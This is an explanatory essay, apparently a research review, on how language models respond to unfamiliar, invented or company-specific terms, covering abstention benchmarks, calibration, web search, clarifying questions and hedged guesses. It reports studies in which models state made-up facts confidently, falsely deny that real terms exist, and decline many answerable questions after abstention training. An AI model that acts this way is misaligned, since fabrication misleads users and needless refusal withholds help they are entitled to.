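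These models clearly learned to decline the problems they were likely to get wrong. It is less clear whether the training made them better at recognising those problems. The model trained without a penalty almost never declined, so it provides no pattern of refusals to compare with theirs. The training may have taught the models to act on a signal they already had.

Maths also gives a model more evidence than an unfamiliar word does, because the model can check a calculation as it works. A failed check is a good reason to decline, but a word like "thible" offers nothing to check. Anyone who used these rewards for terms would also need to count denying that a real term exists as a wrong answer. If the scoring treated denial like "I don't know", the model would lose no points by telling people that real words don't exist.

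### Minecraft items that didn't exist yet

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether abstention training still works on a different task. The questions were about Minecraft, a computer game whose developers keep adding to it. Models could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. It contained answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions, and the other 300 concerned things documented only after that date.

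One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. The answer is four points, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the answer wasn't in the text and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armor exists. Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the wiki, gave a made-up figure of eight points. Qwen3 32B called the armor "not a recognized item in the game", which is a false alarm about a new term.

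Thakur and colleagues count only replies like Gemma's as correct abstentions and report denials separately. The models denied the premise in 32.4% of their replies to the 300 questions without the wiki, and in 13.8% with one search of the old wiki. A few of these questions may depend on a new rule rather than a new name, and the test covers only one game. Even so, these figures are about as close as anyone has come to measuring how often models deny that new terms are real.

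Three of the models had been trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B, trained from Qwen2.5 3B, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while each of the 40 configurations in the main test attempted at least 78.7%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that such training moves models along the existing trade-off between abstaining on unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones, without improving it.

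The trade-off line comes from comparing many models. Comparing each trained model with its own starting point gives more mixed results. In the table, higher d' and J mean that a model better separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | d' | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 | 0.33 |
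| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 | 0.52 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without abstention training | 83.3% | 4.3% | 2.7 | 0.79 |

The two approximate figures come from dividing each model's overall accuracy by its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

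By these measures, the larger Trust-Align model got worse at separating the two kinds of question. The smaller one stayed level on J and fell on d', which relies on the bell-curve assumption. The smaller model's refusals weren't very selective. The original Qwen model scored 43.2% on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions.

Abstain-R1 did better, although much of its apparent gain came from its prompt, which also made the untrained model abstain far more often. With the same prompt, the trained model declined 12 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the untrained model did, and only about three points more of the answerable ones. That improvement is probably too large to be due to chance.

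The comparison is a little unfair to both methods. Trust-Align trains models to answer only from the documents they are given, while this test also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1's training included no documents. All the questions are also about looking things up, rather than whether a term exists.

Searching the wiki helped more than training did. One search raised average correct abstention across the 40 configurations from 17.1% to 56.4%, and it also raised the share of answerable questions attempted from 90.6% to 97.3%. Changing only the threshold for abstaining can't improve both figures. The documents gave the models better evidence, even when they contained only a list of horse armor that didn't include copper.

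Some of the gain was lost when models could ask for up to two more rounds of searching. Correct abstention fell to 46.4%, and accuracy barely changed. For example, GPT-OSS 120B abstained on a question about the Sulfur Cube, a new creature, after one search. After more searching, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

### Reasoning and cautious instructions

The evidence mostly suggests that extra reasoning is not a good way to make doubt more accurate. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions, some with false premises, some with missing details and some with no known answer. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. They often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave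 definite final answers.

That test covered only two pairs of models, all from 2024 and early 2025. Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect in 13 newer models that can run with or without reasoning. Without the wiki, reasoning lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average. It turned 372 admissions of ignorance into denials and made the opposite change only 51 times. With the wiki, the effect varied by model and averaged close to zero.

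Reasoning can make false alarms about new terms both more likely and worse. With reasoning, the model goes from saying it doesn't know copper horse armor to saying that copper horse armor doesn't exist, perhaps because it lists the kinds of horse armor it can recall and treats the list as complete.

Instructing a model takes less work than training it. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described when a model should abstain. The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often without significantly lowering precision, the share of abstentions that were right. This could reflect greater sensitivity, but precision can also hold steady when a model only lowers its threshold for abstaining.

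Suppose a test has 900 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones. A model declines 50% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones, so about 98% of its abstentions are correct. If a lower threshold for abstaining raises those rates to 75% and 27%, this precision falls only to about 96%, although the model now declines nearly three times as many answerable questions. Reporting the share of answerable questions declined would reveal the problem.

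A cautious prompt can even make a model's confidence less informative. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) gave trivia questions to three small models and measured their sensitivity, meaning how well the probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones. A cautious prompt made two of the models refuse 8% to 11% of questions. It also lowered sensitivity slightly, by 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale similar to d'.

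Cacioli also varied temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Measured sensitivity rose with temperature and accuracy fell, although temperature was expected to move only the threshold. For one version of Llama 3, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 75% of the time at the lowest temperature and 86% at the highest, but the share of right answers dropped from 59% to 34%.

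A higher temperature changes the model's answers and spreads out their probabilities, which makes the wrong ones easier to spot even though the model hasn't learned any trivia. A test of terms could show the same false improvement if its invented terms became sillier from one version to the next.

### Moving the threshold without changing sensitivity

Some methods move a model's threshold for saying "yes" with almost no change in its ability to tell cases apart. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool made sense in a given situation. For example, a humidifier makes sense in a very dry room but not in a dangerously wet one. Each tool appears in situations that call for opposite answers, so a model can't do well just by favouring "yes" or "no".

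The researchers first steered the models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations as they answered. On a separate test of when to call a software tool, this made all five steered models more likely to call it. One Mistral model increased its calls from 37% of cases to 55%, but its accuracy fell by three points because many of the extra calls were wrong.

They then made the change permanent by training each of four models to imitate a steered copy of itself. The threshold moved, but sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift also carried over to six other tests. Accuracy on these generally improved where a model had been too reluctant to act. Where it had been too ready to act, accuracy mostly stayed level or fell, by about ten points in the worst case.

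This suggests that a developer could make a model less ready to doubt terms without damaging its ability to separate real ones from invented ones. It would help only if the model doubted too readily to begin with, which a developer can check with a small set of labelled examples. Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each test to set the direction and strength of steering, and avoided a loss of accuracy in 24 of 25 cases. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word worked about as well.

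Part of a model's apparent threshold may be a bias toward one word. When Dong and colleagues reversed their question to ask whether using the tool was a mistake, they found that some models' reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward answering "no". A tester could check for this by asking both "Is 'thible' a real word?" and "Is 'thible' a made-up word?" If a model answers "no" to both, its answers are weak evidence of whether it takes the word to be real.

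Telling a model how common invented terms are should also move its threshold. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this with a different judgment, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. Raising it from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text.

Six models that had not yet been trained as assistants underreacted, with their odds rising on average by a factor of between about 1.2 and 4. Five of the six finished assistants overreacted, with factors from about 39 to more than 50,000. This is partly because assistants give more extreme scores in general, and the size of the effect also changed with the wording. The stated share mainly moved the threshold, while sensitivity changed a little in no consistent direction.

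A developer could therefore tell a workplace assistant that nearly all of the office's unfamiliar terms are real. This would probably reduce its doubts, but nobody could predict by how much. It is safer to get a score from the model and apply the base rate outside the model.

### Why labelled examples help only so far

Training models on correct answers can raise their sensitivity on one type of question without improving their general skill at judging when to act. When Dong and colleagues trained their four models on the right answers to questions about humidifiers and other tools, sensitivity rose in every one, and accuracy on new questions of the same kind increased by 17 to 24 points. On other tests of when to act, however, some scores rose and others fell, and training on shuffled labels produced changes just as large.

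Laubrock found that adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training improved its judgments of newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But its judgments of short chat messages became worse than chance, and it gave human messages higher "AI" scores than AI messages. The features that marked AI writing in the news texts were more typical of human writing in the chats.

Training on invented terms carries the same risk. A model trained on thousands of blends like "entermolecule" could become good at spotting blended scientific terms but start doubting real dialect words because they also look odd. Developers would need to test it on real and invented terms from sources not used in training.

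Models may still be able to improve without new knowledge. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers, to separate human from AI texts. The probes did this well in every model, but the models' own answers were often no better than chance. The training that turns a model into an assistant lowered their sensitivity further, by 0.34 on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, the same kind of training corrected several models' poor answers.

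A model can therefore have information that its answers don't reflect, and training can make the answers reflect more or less of it. It isn't known whether models have such unused information about rare terms. Ferrando and colleagues found features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which isn't the same as separating real names from invented ones.

### Turning a signal into a probability

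The threshold is easy to move, but a developer needs to know where to put it. That requires calibration, which here means converting a signal from the model into a believable probability that a term is invented. Nobody seems to have published such a calibration for matched sets of rare and invented terms, but the steps are standard.

The developer starts by choosing a signal. Four are common:

- The probability that the model assigns to particular words, such as "yes" when asked whether the term is real.
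- The confidence that the model states when asked for a number.
- The agreement between several definitions that the model writes separately.
- The output of a probe on the model's internal activity.

Next comes a held-out set of real and invented terms, which must not include any used to train the model or the probe. The developer records the signal for each term. In general, the stronger the signal, the larger the share of terms that are invented, and a fitted curve describes that relationship. A common choice is the logistic curve:

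P(invented) = 1 / (1 + e^-(a + b × s))

Here s is the signal, b sets how steeply the probability rises with it, and a shifts the curve left or right. A second held-out set tests whether the curve's probabilities are accurate. If they are, roughly one in five of the terms given a probability of about 20% should be invented.

The result then needs adjusting for the base rate. Suppose half of the held-out terms are invented, and the curve gives one term an 80% chance of being invented, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of the terms people ask about are invented, those odds shrink by a factor of 19, to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

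Finally, the developer applies the cost rule. With a 17% chance that the term is invented, the model should treat it as real if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, but express doubt if a miss is nine times as harmful.

These calibration steps can make the number of doubts sensible, but they can't correct the order in which terms rank by suspicion. If "thible" has a stronger signal of invention than "Dock Hill miners' strike", it will still have a higher probability of being invented after calibration.

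Combining signals can make a model's doubt more accurate. If two signals each have a d' of 1 and their errors are unrelated, the best combination has a d' of about 1.4. For rare terms, however, the signals' errors are probably related, since all four signals depend on the same few mentions in the training text.

The ends of the curve also need checking. Cacioli found that scores were more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones in every condition tested, contrary to the simple model of two equally wide bell curves. If real terms vary in a similar way, from the familiar "aspirin" to the obscure "thible", a few could look suspicious enough to be flagged however strict the threshold.

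### How the signals fail on rare terms

The probability a model gives to an answer reflects both its truth and its fluency. Cacioli compared the probabilities that models gave to correct trivia answers and to their own wrong ones. The correct answers usually scored lower, because the wrong ones used wording the models were likely to produce. But the correct answers scored much higher than random wrong answers, so the models did have some information about the truth.

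A model could assign a higher probability to a smooth explanation of an invented phrase than to the correct but old-fashioned dictionary entry for "thible". The probability of the term itself is no better as a test, because an invented term like the "Dock Hill miners' strike" looks ordinary when it is made of common words.

Stated confidence is easy to obtain from any chatbot, but its quality varies widely. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether a person or an AI had written chat messages, and how confident they were. None of them correctly identified more than 16% of the AI messages. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so a different threshold for calling a message AI would have made its nearly useless answers useful. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked such pairs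 correctly only 20% to 34% of the time, so moving its threshold wouldn't have helped.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or didn't carry over to new kinds of question. The most relevant evidence on terms comes from Wu and Xiao, who found that when DeepSeek misread a common word with a private meaning, its stated confidence didn't indicate the mistake.

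*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) lists agreement between repeated answers as one way to derive an "I don't know" from a model that doesn't offer one. The idea is that a model will repeat a fact it has stored but guess differently each time if it has nothing stored. This is plausible for birthdays, but the parts of a term can suggest a meaning, so a model might make the same guess each time about a term it has never seen.

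A developer who relied on agreement between a model's repeated definitions could accept an invented term and doubt a real one. "Levamisole dermatitis" is one of Jung and Gonen's invented terms, but a model could define it ten times and describe a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole every time. The definitions would agree because the two words are real, whether or not doctors use the phrase. "Thible" is a real word with no parts that hint at its meaning, so ten guesses might include a tool, a plant and a unit of measure.

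Agreement between answers also fails as a test for real terms with several meanings. If an acronym stands for one thing in genetics and another in finance, the model may give different answers even if it has learned both meanings. Asking for the definition in a particular field would help, but naming the field also gives the model another hint for making up a meaning when the term is invented.

A single doubt can also be partly due to chance. Mohamadi and colleagues gave one of their puzzle models the same puzzle again when it declined to answer, which raised its share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. But when a model retries an unfamiliar term, it may recall the meaning or make one up, and repetition alone doesn't show which has happened.

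Probes don't depend on the model's written output, but they need access to its internal numbers, which outside developers rarely have for commercial models. They can also learn a different pattern from the one intended. The probe that Laubrock trained on newspaper articles reversed the labels on chat messages, and simple word counts separated the texts about as well as probes did. A probe trained on invented terms might only be detecting the method used to generate them. Before trusting one, a developer should test whether a program that uses only spelling does just as well.

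None of the four signals works for new and local terms, because the model has no record of them, and with a curve fitted to older terms that absence would count as evidence that the term was invented. New terms therefore need their own held-out set, drawn from names that appeared after the model's training data ended.

The curve for that set will probably be almost flat, so the estimate for each new name will be close to the base rate. If 5% of such names are invented, a model without a search tool should doubt them only when a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

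## What should a model say or do when it cannot tell?

A model that can't tell whether a term is real has four reasonable responses. It can look the term up, ask the user, offer an interpretation labelled as a guess, or say only that it doesn't know the term. Denying that the term exists isn't reasonable, because a model's failure to recognise a term doesn't show that nobody uses it.

| Response | What it costs | Works best for | Works badly for |
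|---|---|---|---|
| **Look it up** | Time, money and sometimes privacy | Rare and new terms, and invented terms with no web pages | Local terms, and invented terms that have web pages |
| **Ask the user** | Another message, and somebody has to be there to answer | Local terms | Terms that the user can't trace either |
| **Give a marked guess** | The reader may overlook the mark | Local and new terms whose context suggests a meaning | Invented terms, and anything dangerous to get wrong |
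| **Say only that it's unknown** | The user gets no help | Any term when a wrong guess could do harm | Rare terms that the model partly knows |

### What an empty search shows

The ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps now often search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps the models abstain on invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing.

An empty search is good evidence that a term is invented only if the search would have found a real one. Suppose a search finds a relevant page for 98% of real public terms and, through accidental matches, for 5% of invented ones. Finding nothing is then 47.5 times as likely for an invented term as for a real one. If 5% of the terms people ask about are invented, an empty search raises the probability that a term is invented from 5% to about 71%.

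Now suppose the search finds a relevant page for only 5% of local terms. An empty result is equally likely for local and invented terms, so the probability stays at 5%. We would expect a search for "the lifeboat" to find plenty of pages about boats and none about doctors' appointments, whether or not the receptionists use the phrase.

Real public terms can be hard to find too. Jung and Gonen warn that searches in languages other than English may return too little about real things, which would lead models to doubt more of them. A search can also miss a match because of a difference in spelling. Their invented term "constantflow element" differs from "constant flow element" by one space, and 6.9% of the invented terms they checked had some close variant in their document collection. A model should try a few variants before it concludes that there are no matches.

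Some organisations can't allow web searches at all. Jung and Gonen give the examples of health and national security, where mistakes also tend to matter most. Even in an ordinary company, typing the code name of an unreleased product into a public search engine discloses it.

### Can a model search too much?

Search can also make a model more likely to answer unanswerable questions. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or left out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). With search, the models could query Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

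| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstention on all unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Abstention on false premises | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Abstention on questions with missing details | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

Xie and colleagues measure the computation used in tokens, the pieces in which models read and write text. They count a token written as one, a token read as a quarter, and a search as 500. By that count, search doubled the tokens used per correct response.

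The average drop in abstention is misleadingly large, because well over half of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost about 2.5 percentage points on average. For most of these models, then, search led to many more right answers and slightly less abstention.

How often the models abstained depended more on what the search found than on whether they searched. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. The six models in this comparison abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every sorted document suggested there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every one seemed to support an answer.

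Discouraging documents made up only 13% to 22% of the search results for unanswerable questions. People mostly write about things that exist. Nobody publishes a page explaining that "entermolecule chemistry" isn't a branch of chemistry, so a model has to infer this from the lack of pages about it.

Thakur and colleagues found the opposite effect in their Minecraft test, where one search of the game's wiki more than tripled correct abstention. The difference may come from the source searched. A wiki that lists every kind of horse armour makes a missing kind easy to spot, whereas Wikipedia has something loosely relevant to almost any question.

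According to both studies, repeated searching is risky. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, it stopped getting more answers right after about seven searches but kept abstaining less often. For an unfamiliar term, one search of a source that ought to list it is probably more useful than ten searches of the open web.

Xie and colleagues tested three changes on six models: telling them that abstaining was acceptable, showing them examples, and having them first judge whether the question had an answer. Each change raised abstention on unanswerable questions from about 50% to between 60% and 63%, and reduced correct answers by less than two percentage points. The gain outweighs the loss, but the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the test wasn't designed around unfamiliar terms.

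### When a search confirms an invention

Sometimes a search finds pages about something made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how this happened with bixonimania, the fake eye condition. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team put out only two blog posts and two preprints about it. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. The documents were so recent that the chatbots had probably found them on the web rather than learned them in training.

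Perplexity's AI search engine also treated bixonimania as a real disease, according to Futurism. ChatGPT first called it "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but described it as real when asked a few days later.

A model that only checked whether the pages existed would have been fooled, but a close reading would have turned up several warnings. One preprint stated plainly that it was made up, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and all four documents came from one team within a short time.

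Real terms that are rare or new may also have only a handful of pages, so a small number of results isn't a good reason for doubt. It is more useful to check who wrote the pages and when. "Thible" appears in a novel from 1847, so nobody made it up to fool a chatbot. A new product usually has a page on its maker's website. Bixonimania had no history, and no independent authors had written about it.

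The condition now has its own Wikipedia page, so a search today should reveal the hoax, but most invented terms never become famous enough to get one.

### Glossaries and company documents

A model should look up local terms in the organisation's own material. Wu and Xiao's experiments showed that a definition can help a model a lot, but that an automatic search of a long document often fails to find it.

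Other company documents are also hard to search. Raghavan and colleagues cite a test called HERB, in which the best document-searching systems averaged about 33% on a mixed collection of company material, mainly because they failed to find the right documents.

A short glossary avoids that problem because the model can read all of it before every conversation. Three hundred terms at 25 words each come to 7,500 words, which current models can easily read. Google's file of current model names for coding assistants works much the same way.

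A glossary can also catch familiar words that have a private meaning. A model rarely flags a word such as "Trademarks" as unfamiliar, but it will find the private meaning if it compares every word of a request with the glossary.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of company glossaries. Their main weakness is that staff coin terms faster than anyone writes them down. An entry is strong evidence that a term is real, but if "the lifeboat" isn't in the surgery's glossary, that is only weak evidence that the receptionists don't say it.

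### Asking the user

When the glossary has no entry for a term, the person who typed it may well know what it means. Yet models seem to rarely ask. In Xie and colleagues' test, a clarifying question such as "Which Georgia do you mean?" would have counted as abstaining. Without search, the models abstained in any form on only 27.7% of the questions with missing details, and they abstained even less often with search.

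A good clarifying question tells the user what the model is missing, whereas "Could you clarify?" leaves the user to work that out. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) contrasts "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The first fits an abbreviation with several common meanings, such as "PO", and the second fits a term the model doesn't know, such as "FZ", a label used only within a sales department.

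Asking the user where a term came from is often better than asking whether it is real. The man in the sewing class may not know whether "sorrel seam" is a proper term, but he can say that his classmate told him about it, and then he knows whom to ask. Asking this way also avoids suggesting that he made a mistake.

In an automated job there may be no user to ask, as when Claude came across "FZ" in an email while looking for sales opportunities. Claude could still have listed the email as one it couldn't interpret, and the sales manager would have seen the question later.

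### Marking a guess as a guess

If nobody can answer straight away, the model can offer its best reading and mark it as uncertain. Yona and colleagues argue for the same approach for factual claims in general. They reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, and call a suitably hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

They mainly argue that a model that abstains to avoid errors must also withhold many right answers, because its confidence doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. In the studies they review, a model's confidence is typically higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. They simulated a model near the bottom of that range, at 71%, which gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even at 85%, it would have to withhold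 about 28%.

If a model hedged every answer, readers couldn't tell which ones to distrust. Yona and colleagues want each hedge to match the model's own uncertainty, which they define by how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. By this standard, a model should sound sure when it would give the same answer every time, and hedge more as conflicting answers become more likely.

That standard doesn't work well for invented terms with meaningful parts, such as "levamisole dermatitis", because a model may make the same guess every time. Yona and colleagues would call the resulting confident error an honest mistake, which only more knowledge can fix.

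When a term is unfamiliar, the model needs to state separately whether it recognises the term and what the term probably means. For example, it could say, "I don't know 'levamisole dermatitis' as an established term. From its parts, it would mean a skin inflammation caused by levamisole." The model can be sure of the second statement even if it can't tell whether anyone uses the phrase.

Yona and colleagues warn that a model trained to hedge might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Such a model would doubt "thible" even if it knew the word.

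People may also prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be small, such as a flag on one date or one line of code, and needn't interrupt the rest. The argument is sensible, but they don't test it on users.

### Do readers notice the doubt?

A hedge protects only the readers who notice and understand it. *Pushback in a Haystack* measured both how models word their corrections and how readers interpret them. The researchers took false statements from exam questions in five languages and put them into ordinary requests. In one request, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms related to the statement. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

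The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to such requests, but often not clearly. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an outright correction. The others used phrases such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". Of all the replies, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, rising to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replies averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained the pushback.

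The researchers then showed replies to 300 people who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person read five replies of one type and rated how accurate the false statement was before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only explicit correction reliably shifted the ratings toward "inaccurate". Even after explicit correction, they rated the false statement inaccurate less than half the time.

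| Type of reply | English speakers' ratings of "inaccurate" | German speakers' ratings of "inaccurate" |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit correction | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly changed ratings. With three languages and four types of reply, each group had about 25 people if the researchers divided them evenly, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study. The Chinese speakers were also more educated on average.

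A model can't safely copy the study's most effective wording, "This is false", when a term is unfamiliar, because that would deny that the term exists. The nearest safe equivalent is to say plainly at the start of the reply that it doesn't know the term. The study didn't test that wording. It also can't show how much a clear but mistaken doubt would weaken someone's belief in a real term, because every statement its participants read was false.

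To make models more critical, the researchers started some replies with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. This increased pushback, in some English cases to the level the models reached when asked directly whether a statement was true, but here too some of the increase came with more objections to true statements.

The models were also less likely to challenge a statement the user attributed to a textbook than one attributed to a friend. This deference is a weakness when the statement is false, but it is partly justified when a term is unfamiliar, because a textbook is much better evidence that people use the term than a friend's remark is.

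### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both ask for honesty about uncertainty. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the new version includes being truthful about uncertainty. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

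OpenAI's earlier guidance is more specific about asking. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. It also recommended expressing uncertainty to reduce the harm from errors. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz lists a guideline from another earlier version, "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This advice probably still reflects OpenAI's intentions, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the latest version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

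Anthropic states in its constitution for Claude that Claude "acknowledges its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant", a line quoted in the online commentary *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic also asks Claude to be "calibrated" in the section on honesty.

A model that is honest about its uncertainty won't deny that a term exists just because it doesn't recognise it. Honesty doesn't help much with choosing whether to ask a question, guess or admit not knowing, because all three can be honest. OpenAI's 2025 advice is more useful here, because it bases the choice on whether the next action depends on the assumption.

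### One unknown abbreviation at work

Suppose a new employee at a furniture-hire company tells the company's AI assistant, "Email the Leeds warehouse for the WDL, then invoice the hotel." The assistant doesn't know what "WDL" means here. It could be the company's own term for the warehouse damage list, which records what came back broken and so what the hotel owes. Or a program could have made up the abbreviation when summarising a meeting, and the employee copied it without realising.

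| The assistant's response | If WDL is the warehouse damage list | If a program made WDL up |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | It finds win-draw-loss records in sport, which don't help | It finds the same records |
| Checks the company glossary | It finds the meaning, if somebody has added it | It finds nothing, which proves little |
| Asks where she saw the term | She names a colleague, who explains it | She names the meeting summary and checks it against the recording |
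| Drafts the email, says it doesn't know the term and guesses "warehouse delivery log" | The warehouse sends the right list despite the wrong guess | The warehouse asks what a WDL is |
| Says only that it doesn't know the term | She has to explain it before she gets an email | She gets no email, but no false meaning either |

The best response differs between the two halves of the job. The email hardly depends on what WDL means, because the warehouse staff will know whether they have one. If the assistant leaves the abbreviation as she wrote it and tells her it doesn't recognise the term, the worst likely result is a puzzled reply from Leeds.

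The invoice does depend on what WDL means. If the assistant assumes it is a delivery log, it may leave the broken chairs off the hotel's bill. It should therefore draft the email now and wait for the warehouse's answer before preparing the invoice. This works whether or not the term is real, so the assistant doesn't have to decide.

### Do marked guesses let invented terms through?

This approach will let some invented terms through. A user may copy the guess into a document without the hedge, and the results for indirect pushback suggest that many readers overlook hedges. Even a plain disclaimer didn't stop bixonimania from spreading. BullshitBench would probably give a hedged guess half credit at most.

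How much this matters depends on how many of the terms are invented. Suppose an office assistant comes across 99 real terms and one invented term, all unfamiliar, and misreads 12.7% of the real ones, the rate at which GPT-6 Astra misread Wu and Xiao's made-up words. The assistant would guess right on about 86 of the real terms and wrong on about 13, and it would give the invented term a meaning it doesn't have.

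A model that refused to guess would avoid explaining the one invented term and giving 13 wrong meanings, but it would also withhold 86 useful readings. The number of right guesses would probably be lower than 86, because Wu and Xiao used multiple-choice questions. Still, in an office like this, hedging would mostly protect people from wrong meanings of real terms.

The case for guessing is weaker at a library's reference desk, where invented references are much more common and librarians have catalogues to check. There the assistant should look up the reference first, and a guess about what a missing book contains would be of little use.

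Better wording could answer part of the objection. A model could write "I don't know the term WDL. It may mean the warehouse delivery log", which admits the gap in a separate sentence, instead of "the WDL, likely the warehouse delivery log", which is easy to read as a fact. In a draft, the model could put a query in brackets beside the term, where it would stay with the text when somebody copied it. Both ideas would be easy to test on readers.

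The objection is decisive where a wrong guess could injure someone. If a nurse asks for the dose of a drug that the model doesn't recognise, she might use even a hedged number. The model should say that it doesn't recognise the drug and suggest checking the hospital's official list of medicines. It should add no details about similar drugs, because models sometimes make false claims even when they decline to answer. If the drug is real, the false alarm delays her by a few minutes.
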